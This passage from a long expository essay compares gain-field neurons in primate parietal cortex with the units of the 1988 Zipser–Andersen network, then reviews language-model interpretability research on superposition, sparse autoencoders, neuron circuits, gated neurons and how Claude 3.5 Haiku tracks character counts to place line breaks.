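The share of head-centred neurons may also depend on what the animal is doing. Caruso and colleagues had earlier found more of these neurons in the same areas than the 2023 study did. Their monkeys had to look at the test stimuli, while the monkeys in the 2023 study could ignore them, so attention may explain some of the difference. Caruso's group also mixed in trials with sounds, which the brain locates relative to the head. The 1988 network had no input for attention or hearing, so its coordinates could not change with either.

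Some researchers have used the layered network to help interpret human brain scans. Fujiwara, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Diverse coordinate frames on sensorimotor areas in visuomotor transformation*, scanned 12 people who pushed with the wrist in eight directions while the forearm was in one of two postures. They estimated how far each region's code for direction rotated when the forearm turned by 90°. A code tied to the outside world should not rotate, while one tied to the wrist muscles should rotate by about 59°. The estimate for the posterior parietal cortex was 19°, which they took as a possible sign that it acts as the network's middle layer. But the 95% interval runs from about −3° to 41°, which includes zero. They also report the same estimate and interval for the primary visual cortex, which they count as tied to the outside world. The scans therefore give little support for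 a middle layer, and the interpretation probably relied heavily on the network.

### Gain that arrives late

The most direct challenge to the idea that the brain uses gain fields to locate targets is their timing. Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012), in *The postsaccadic unreliability of gain fields*, studied LIP in monkeys just after a saccade. For at least 150 milliseconds, the size of the neurons' visual responses did not reliably reflect the new eye position, yet the monkeys' behaviour stayed accurate.

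They measured the delay with an index that is 1 when a neuron's response matches the old eye position and 0 when it matches the new one. Suppose a neuron normally fires 30 spikes per second to a stimulus at the old eye position and 10 at the new one. If it fires 25 just after the saccade, the index is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75.

Suppose the eyes jump from straight ahead to 20° right and an object then appears 10° to the left of the centre of gaze. The object is 10° to the right of straight ahead, but a network that still used the old eye position would place it 10° to the left, and a hand guided by that result would miss by 20°. People and monkeys move their eyes about three times a second, so such a network could be wrong nearly half the time. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary published with the study, concluded that these gain fields change too slowly to help compute the targets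 of upcoming saccades.

Xu and colleagues suggested that gain fields could have another function, helping to recalibrate the brain's internal copy of the movement command after an eye movement. If they are right, the 1988 network developed units like those in the parietal cortex while learning a task that the real neurons do not perform, or at least not in time for the next eye movement. Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network had already shown how easily this can happen.

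The delay may not occur in every brain area. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion in cortical area MST* reports that in MST, an area that responds to visual motion, eye position affected neurons' responses almost as soon as the eye arrived. A slow gain field might also be fast enough for reaching, which usually takes longer than a saccade. Neither point supports the claim that gain fields in LIP guide saccades.

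### Reading eye position from many neurons

Graf and Andersen (2014) gave a more ambitious reply in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, arguing that Xu's group had looked for the eye-position signal in single neurons, while the signal was accurate in the population. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in 51 groups while monkeys made saccades from one of nine points on a grid to one of the eight neighbouring points. A statistical decoder could estimate the starting position, the direction of the saccade and the final position before, during and after the movement. The decoder did almost as well with twenty well-chosen neurons as with many more, but significantly worse with the groups that were actually recorded together.

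Graf and Andersen conclude that gain fields "are updated almost instantly", which goes further than their evidence. In this task, the starting point and direction of the saccade together determine the final position exactly. A population that carries both can therefore reveal where the eyes have landed even if no signal for the new eye position has arrived. Xu and colleagues instead measured the size of the response to a visual stimulus after the saccade, so both results could be right.

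Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2016), in *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*, made a similar argument from recordings of 276 neurons in LIP, VIP and two motion areas. Like Xu's group, they found that single neurons did not track the eye reliably. But a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates followed the eye through a saccade when tested on trials that were not used to fit the weights. With other weights, the sum could predict a movement about 100 milliseconds ahead or reproduce it up to 200 milliseconds late.

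Morris and colleagues' decoder had an easier task than the title suggests. The monkeys made saccades of about 10°, either rightward or downward, from five starting points, and the researchers averaged over the starting points before fitting the weights. The decoder therefore only had to work out when the eyes moved and in which of two directions, rather than where they were pointing in general.

Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, used a simulation of LIP to show how slow neurons and an accurate population can exist together. The simulation has two groups of gain-field neurons. One group receives a signal from the eye muscles that arrives 120 to 250 milliseconds late. The other receives a corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command to move the eyes, which builds up shortly before the saccade and fades soon after it begins. The late group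 behaved much like Xu's neurons, but a linear decoder could still track the current eye position from the two groups together. The decoder did almost as well without the late group, so the accuracy came from the corollary discharge.

Stocks and Hamker set the model's delays to imitate Xu's recordings, so the agreement between them is expected. The model is more useful for showing that the two sets of findings are compatible. Stocks and Hamker also warn against concluding that the brain uses such a decoder. Theirs needs a different set of weights for each saccade and the true eye position during training, and the brain would need a source for that position.

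Other explanations give gain fields a smaller role. *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping to Predictive Eye Position Updating* considers gain fields a possible source of predictive eye-position signals but finds stronger evidence for the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. *A circuit model for transsaccadic space updating and mislocalization* (Wang, Tsien and colleagues, 2025) starts from shifts in receptive fields in LIP and the frontal eye fields around the time of a saccade. It uses them to explain why the world looks stable yet people misjudge the position of brief flashes.

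The evidence that LIP has access to locations beyond the retina is better than the evidence for how it gets them. *A spatial memory signal* (Semework, Steenrod and Goldberg, 2018) reports that LIP neurons responded when a saccade brought an empty spot into their receptive field, if a stimulus had appeared there on earlier trials. They did so even if the stimulus had never fallen in their receptive field. So LIP does seem to deal with the same problem as the network. But the memory response was usually weaker and later than the visual one, and the information could have come from another area.

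### Which algorithm?

The claim that the brain and a trained network share an algorithm can refer either to how the weights came about or to how the finished network turns its inputs into an answer.

Most early criticism concerned how the networks learned. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that back-propagation would require information to travel rapidly backwards along nerve fibres. Mender and Stringer (2013), in *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas*, doubt that the cortex has the error signal that Mazzoni and colleagues used in place of back-propagation. Their model relies instead on trace learning, which Navarro and colleagues later used to form head-centred neurons without a teacher. As evidence that the eyes move more often than the head, they cite observations in which eye movements alone made up 33% of the time spent moving and head movements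 alone 13%.

Their model also matters for the second meaning because it starts from gain fields and learns the head-centred neurons, whereas the 1988 network learned both. Neurons with gain fields fit both accounts equally well, so recording more of them cannot distinguish the two.

Robinson (1992), in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, was much more pessimistic. He argued that hidden units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", and that an engineer who trained a network to control a complicated machine would never expect to understand the network by examining them. Yet neurophysiologists spend their careers studying the brain this way. He also argued that someone who knows exactly what a system does, and can describe it with elegant mathematics, still learns very little about how its cells will behave. In an earlier paper, he had worried that in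 systems more complicated than the one that moves the eyes, single units would reveal little about the system's purpose, "never mind how" it worked.

If Robinson is right, it is puzzling that the 1988 network, trained only on a task, produced units like real cells. The most likely explanation is that the units matched real cells on a property that is easy to produce, and such a match reveals little about the surrounding steps of the computation. But Robinson goes too far in concluding that cell-by-cell explanation is futile. In an artificial network, researchers can replace the activity of chosen units and see how the output changes, which provides much more information than tuning curves. His argument is strongest against inferring an algorithm from recordings alone.

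### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins give the most developed argument on the other side in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. Two systems that perform an easy task may therefore have nothing else in common. But if a network and a brain both succeed at a hard enough task, they conclude, a resemblance between them is not a coincidence, and the task's demands help explain why the brain is built as it is.

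The argument is attractive, and it implies that the 1988 result is weak evidence that the brain computes the same way, because the task was easy and had more than one solution even with the Gaussian output code. A much better test would be a version of the task in which the network had to guide an arm using moving images, across saccades and with delayed signals from the eye muscles.

Difficulty is not easy to measure, however. Most of Schaeffer's networks learned to path integrate without grid cells, so that task evidently has several solutions. A defender can reply that the task was not hard enough, and can say the same about every failure to converge unless we specify in advance how hard a task must be. The networks also have to agree with the brain, not just with each other. Many artificial networks may converge because they share an architecture and a training method, and adding more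 networks of the same kind does not test that possibility.

### The same dispute about vision models

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised these questions again for modern networks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Many researchers called image-classifying networks the best models of human vision because they predicted brain activity and human errors better than other models. Bowers and colleagues objected that such comparisons do not test which features of an image produce the predictions. For example, if every photograph of a fish in a test set also shows water, a unit that responds to ripples will predict the activity of a neuron that responds to fish. They also argued that the networks account for almost none of the findings of experimental psychology, and called for experiments that vary one property at a time.

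The journal published the article with many replies. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, Tal Golan and colleagues argue that a psychological finding that one network fails to reproduce counts against that particular combination of architecture, training images and objective, and that researchers should build another. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that progress needs models that take actual images as input and a common scheme for evaluating them. A verbal theory may fit an experiment on illusions without predicting anything about a new photograph.

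The gain-field models support both sides. The 1988 network produced no peaked gain fields, and later modellers obtained them by changing the eye-position inputs from linear to bell-shaped. The model worked as a language for hypotheses should, because its failure pointed to a specific wrong assumption. But if modellers may revise the inputs, the output code and the feedback until the units match, the final match is no longer evidence that the task explains the units. The controlled experiments Bowers demands are a better safeguard. One such experiment is to vary retinal position and eye position independently, which reveals more about gain fields than a high score on a set of photographs would.

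### A prediction that rivals do not share

How much a resemblance should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the brain computed in some other way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the cortex goes through the same steps as the network. Gain fields are 90% likely if it does, say, and 60% likely if it doesn't, since so many other models produce them. Finding gain fields then raises the reader's estimate only to 33%. A result that is also 90% likely on the network's account but only 5% likely otherwise would raise it to 86%. (The numbers are invented, but the difference between 60% and 5% is the important part.)

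In 2005, Avillac and colleagues predicted from their model, and from the sensory inputs to each area, that LIP and the frontal eye fields would have largely retinotopic visual receptive fields. The 2023 recordings matched this prediction, but they do not favour the model over the 1988 network, because the hidden units of both can be retinotopic.

A more revealing experiment would record from the same LIP neurons with and without sounds like those in Caruso's experiment. Yang and colleagues suggest that if feedback from head-centred neurons shifts receptive fields in LIP, mixing in sounds might strengthen that feedback and make the same neurons more head-centred. In a network without feedback, the peaks of the receptive fields could not move. The experimenter would have to keep the monkey's attention to the visual stimuli constant, since attention might have the same effect.

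For saccades, Xu and colleagues have in effect already tested whether the brain simply reads a target's location from the gain fields in LIP. If it did, an index of 0.75 after a 20° saccade should produce an error of around 15°, assuming planar gain. The monkeys were accurate, which is strong evidence against that simple version. Stocks and Hamker's model can explain their accuracy because it adds a copy of the eye-movement command. People and monkeys tend to misjudge a flash in darkness just before a saccade, seeing it too far in the direction of the movement. The model predicts that suppressing the copy would remove most of these errors and produce large errors in the opposite direction during and after the saccade. Before anyone does the experiment, it would be worth calculating whether Wang and Tsien's circuit model predicts the same thing.

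None of these tests checks the original idea that learning to locate objects shapes the gain fields. An experimenter could test it by fitting a monkey with lenses whose distortion depends on where the eyes point, and recording the same area 7a neurons before and after the monkey learns to reach accurately. Pouget and Sejnowski's basis functions would keep their gain fields, because only the connections that read them out need to change. Back-propagation would normally change the hidden units as well. Before the experiment, a modeller could retrain the 1988 network on the distorted task and publish a prediction of how far the gain fields should tilt, and in which direction. An ordinary prism would be a poor choice because it produces a constant shift, which the network could correct by adjusting only the biases of its output units.

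## What plays the part of the neuron in a large language model?

The 1988 network had only nine hidden units between input and output, so they were the obvious things to compare with neurons. A large language model has several candidates. Some researchers study single units, while others think a direction, meaning a pattern across many units, is the better counterpart.

### What a transformer computes

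Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own results to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In layer i,

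rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the feed-forward part. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In "The secretaries near the cars have", for example, they can carry the fact that the subject is plural forward to the place where the verb belongs. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Each of its neurons computes weighted sums of the residual stream and passes them through a nonlinear function, and a further set of weights turns the neurons' activity into a vector to add to the stream.

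These feed-forward neurons are the closest counterparts to the 1988 hidden units. The individual numbers in the residual stream are weaker candidates because, if a rotation mixed them, later weights could undo it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore usually uses the word "neuron" only for units whose axes the architecture makes special, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each unit.

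### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Feed-forward neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A unit with a gain field also combines two signals, retinal position and eye position, but those belong to one calculation, while no obvious calculation would need both citations and Korean text.

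One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in its activity. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose the layer stores features A, B and C as three directions 120° apart. To read a feature back, one multiplies each unit's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

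| Features present | Activity of the two units | Totals for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Any feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. If each occurs independently 10% of the time, about one in ten of the inputs that contain any feature will contain more than one; at 1%, about one in a hundred will. The units are hard to interpret because the first has the same activity for B as for C, and the second responds to both, with opposite signs.

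Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

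Superposition can also hide features from linear decoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two sparse features that share one dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a decoder that replaces negative values with zero can recover both almost perfectly when the features are rare enough. A researcher who tries only linear decoders could wrongly conclude that the layer has lost the information.

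A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating features that are at right angles to one another makes every neuron respond to several of them, although none of the features overlap. The training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single binary neuron that must predict the next token from four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, although the neuron is less interpretable.

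### Rewriting activity with a sparse dictionary

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on a layer's recorded activity. It approximates each activity vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d form a fixed dictionary, usually much larger than the number of units, and b is a constant vector. The activations f measure how strongly each feature is present, and most should be zero. The autoencoder calculates each f by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a bias and replacing a negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations.

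The penalty is necessary because many combinations of features can produce the same activity. In the example with three features, A + B and 2A + 2B + C both produce activities of 0.5 and 0.87, because the three directions add up to zero. The activations sum to 2 for the first combination and 5 for the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activity vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096, including features for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing data as text. A person rated how well they could interpret the responses of neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it responded to. The median score for features, rated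 over separate ranges of activation, was 12, meaning the rater had a confident and specific hypothesis. Replacing the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's approximation kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

Features respond to the model's input and also affect its output. Raising the base64 feature made the model more likely to produce base64 text. This is better evidence than a good description of the feature alone, because the autoencoder had no access to what the rest of the model did with the activity.

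But the features in a dictionary depend on its size and on the autoencoder's random starting weights, so the dictionary is not a fixed list of the model's parts. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Anyone who reports that a model has a particular neuron-like feature should therefore check that it reappears with another seed and dictionary size. This includes the features that researchers have linked to deciding where to break a line of text.

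### What a dictionary finds in an untrained transformer

Features might appear even in an untrained model, as face units do in untrained vision networks. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their transformer. The dictionary they learned from the shuffled model contained many features for single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop, and others they could not interpret.

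Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on a larger scale, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its starting weights and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size, one of which kept the trained token vectors. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector in place of each token, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

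They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and used it to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated that feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, and the control with random token vectors scored near chance. The smallest random models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

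The features were different, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, so a typical feature responded to one or a few tokens. A description like "this feature responds to the word 'file'" is easy to write and check, so such a feature will get a high score if the score is based on how accurate the description is.

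Other researchers responded in roughly this way. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues object to using the average score as proof that the method has found something the model learned, but they do not claim that it finds nothing in trained models.

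In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder. In the version they emphasise, each dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored close to the unrestricted autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a named concept with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

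Directions kept "close" to their starting points can learn more than that word suggests. The rule allowed any direction whose cosine with its starting point was at least 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas two random directions in that model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, some of the gaps were larger. Explained variance was 0.58 instead of 0.85 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score was about 0.6 instead of 0.73 in another. On the test for named concepts, the fully fixed version still did about as well as the unrestricted one.

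Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built 100-dimensional activity vectors from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were present at a time, and some appeared far more often than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reproduce a layer's activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

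*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to other methods, including causal analyses, which can also give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish.

### Are a hundred neurons enough?

A neuron may be hard to describe but still be a useful unit for explaining what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has", despite the noun in between.

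For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set the others to their average activity. They then measured faithfulness, the share of the original preference that remained, on 40 new pairs. Suppose the preference is normally 4 points, falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average, and is 3.8 when only the chosen neurons work normally. Faithfulness is then 0.95. They also did the reverse, disabling the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

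About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better for the same number of units. (The count treats one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.)

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the feed-forward part's output, after the last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activity instead, which reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

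This is compatible with the low ratings that Bricken and colleagues gave to single neurons. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons a behaviour needs, and a neuron that helps with verbs could also respond to citations. De Varda and colleagues asked instead whether the same tuning recurs in different models.

Arora and colleagues found some neurons with an understandable role. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

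The 23 neurons were selected because they made sense, so they cannot show how interpretable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to understand easily. The results for verbs, by contrast, cover whole sets of neurons but only four simple sentence patterns.

### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic, as in the example with four contexts.

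In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers trained models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, but forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. They then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving a particular skill.

One skill was closing quoted text in Python code with the type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit used five channels of the residual stream, two feed-forward neurons and part of a later attention layer. One neuron's output indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other's indicates whether it is single or double. The attention layer copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

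Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights were easier to interpret but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run. OpenAI says its examples are much smaller than the leading models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The researchers could also only partly explain the circuits for more complicated skills, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

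Neurons in a language model can have clear roles if the modeller limits the number of connections. Whittington and Dorrell similarly argue that limits on energy favour separate units. In both cases, a constraint that is not part of the task makes single units easier to interpret, and an ordinary language model may not have such a constraint.

### Neurons that multiply

Many recent language models, including Llama, have a type of feed-forward neuron that the 1988 network lacked. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies one, after passing it through a curve, by the other:

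activity = Swish(gate sum) × input sum

Swish(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero when z is strongly negative, slightly negative when z is just below zero, and close to z when z is large. The neuron then multiplies its output direction by this activity and adds the result to the residual stream. In an invented example, the input sum is 1, 3 and 1 for an object at the left, centre and right of some range, while another signal sets the gate sum.

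| Gate sum | Swish | Activity: left, centre, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73, 2.19, 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76, 5.28, 1.76 |

The second signal scales the whole response without moving its peak. This is Andersen and Zipser's equation A = G × W, which their hidden units only approximated by adding signals and passing the sum through a sigmoid. The designers of the gated architecture built in the multiplication, so a gated neuron multiplies even with random weights. Finding gain modulation in such a model is therefore not evidence that the model learned it.

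Training still determines what the neuron multiplies. Both sums draw on the same residual stream, so with random weights each would contain some of both signals, and one signal would not simply scale the response to the other. A clean gain field requires one sum to follow the first signal and the other to follow the second.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 language models by comparing the weights within each neuron. A neuron detects a gate direction and an input direction, and adds an output direction to the stream. They counted two directions as related if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

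| Output compared with input direction | Output related to gate direction | Output unrelated to gate direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens something already in the stream, by an amount that depends on a separate gate. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons, and up to 50% in layers 7 to 11, had an output related to at least one of the directions they detected. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models had many of them in the early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion at the end.

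Conditional enrichment often differs from a gain field, despite sounding much like one, because the gate doesn't carry a second variable. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that promotes "well", for instance after "Oh". Its gate and input directions both detect signs that "well" is coming, which they call double checking. Two directions at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a third, (1, 1), so a neuron can test for one concept in two ways and respond more selectively. Identifying a gain field would require showing that the gate and input sums follow different variables.

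Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights and left tests of what the neurons do, such as ablation, for later. They also report no untrained control, but geometry can partly replace it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an untrained model should have virtually no neurons whose output is related to what they detect. The 25% must therefore come almost entirely from training. The gate and input directions would also be nearly at right angles before training. Gerstner and Schütze found them nearly at right angles in most trained neurons and suggest that this is because double checking is useful, but many of those pairs may have stayed as they started.

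## Do language models form representations like place cells or gain fields?

The best-studied candidate for a place-like code in a language model comes from line breaking. Source code, emails and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A person can see where a line ends, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, without the length of each token in characters or the width of the page.

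In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called" already has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model therefore has to combine the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the word it is about to predict, none of which is a training target.

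Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku was placing line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features on a curve

Ten of the ten million features in a crosscoder, the sparse dictionary used to examine the model, followed the character count smoothly. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges were wider for larger counts, and two features were active at once for most counts.

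The researchers then averaged the model's activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, showed that six directions held 95% of the variance. The 150 averages form a twisting curve within those six dimensions. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each feature.

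A weighted sum of the activity also estimates the count very well (R² = 0.985), even though a straight line from the origin would be a poor way to store it. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, which removes most differences in length, and all the points on such a line have the same direction. On a circle, each count has its own direction, but neighbouring counts are still hard to tell apart. Adding a second circle in two further dimensions, around which the counts move three times as fast, separates neighbouring counts better. The table shows the cosine similarity between two counts in these invented codes.

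| Distance between the counts on the first circle | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 |

With two circles, the similarity falls faster, but it becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in Haiku and call it ringing. They also produced it in a simulation without text, where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled all the others. Ringing is therefore likely whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions, and it is weak evidence of what the model does with the count.

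Several attention heads in Haiku's first layer estimate the character count afresh at each token, mostly from the number of tokens since the last line break, rather than by path integration. Each head puts all its attention on the break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads it over recent tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so a head that attends only to the break for four tokens starts with an estimate of around 16 characters. The head switches to a higher estimate as the break drops out of its range, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

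Different attention heads switch at different points. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve. Five first-layer heads estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Matching the count to the line width

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on the tokens that contain line breaks. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. For each earlier token, it multiplies the matching entries of the query and key and adds the products. The resulting score determines how much information the head takes from that token.

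Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each count and each width, then compared these directions before and after one attention head's weights turned counts into queries and widths into keys. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine of only about 0.25. In the head's own space, each count best matched a slightly larger width, with a cosine near 1. The head's score is therefore highest shortly before the line is full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

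A hypothetical two-dimensional attention head shows how this can work for any width. If each character corresponds to 2° on a circle and the head rotates the count forward by five characters, the score is cos(2° × (width − count − 5)).

| Count | Score, width 50 | Score, width 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 60 | – | 0.87 |
| 75 | – | 1 |

The score peaks five characters before the end of both the 50-character line and the 80-character line. If the model stored the character count and the line length each as a single number, it could only multiply them. At a count of 45, the score would then be 2,250 for the shorter line and 3,600 for the longer one, even though the longer one has 35 characters left.

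The head works because one linear transformation can slide the whole curve along itself, moving each count close to the position of a slightly larger one. The curves from the simulation with attracting and repelling points generally can't be shifted this way, so this property is better evidence than the ringing that the shape suits the task.

One head can't distinguish all the distances, because its score is similar on both sides of the peak. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range.

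Finally, the model compares the space remaining with the length of the likely next word. Its late layers represent these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

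### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the count subspace from one early layer and comparing the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

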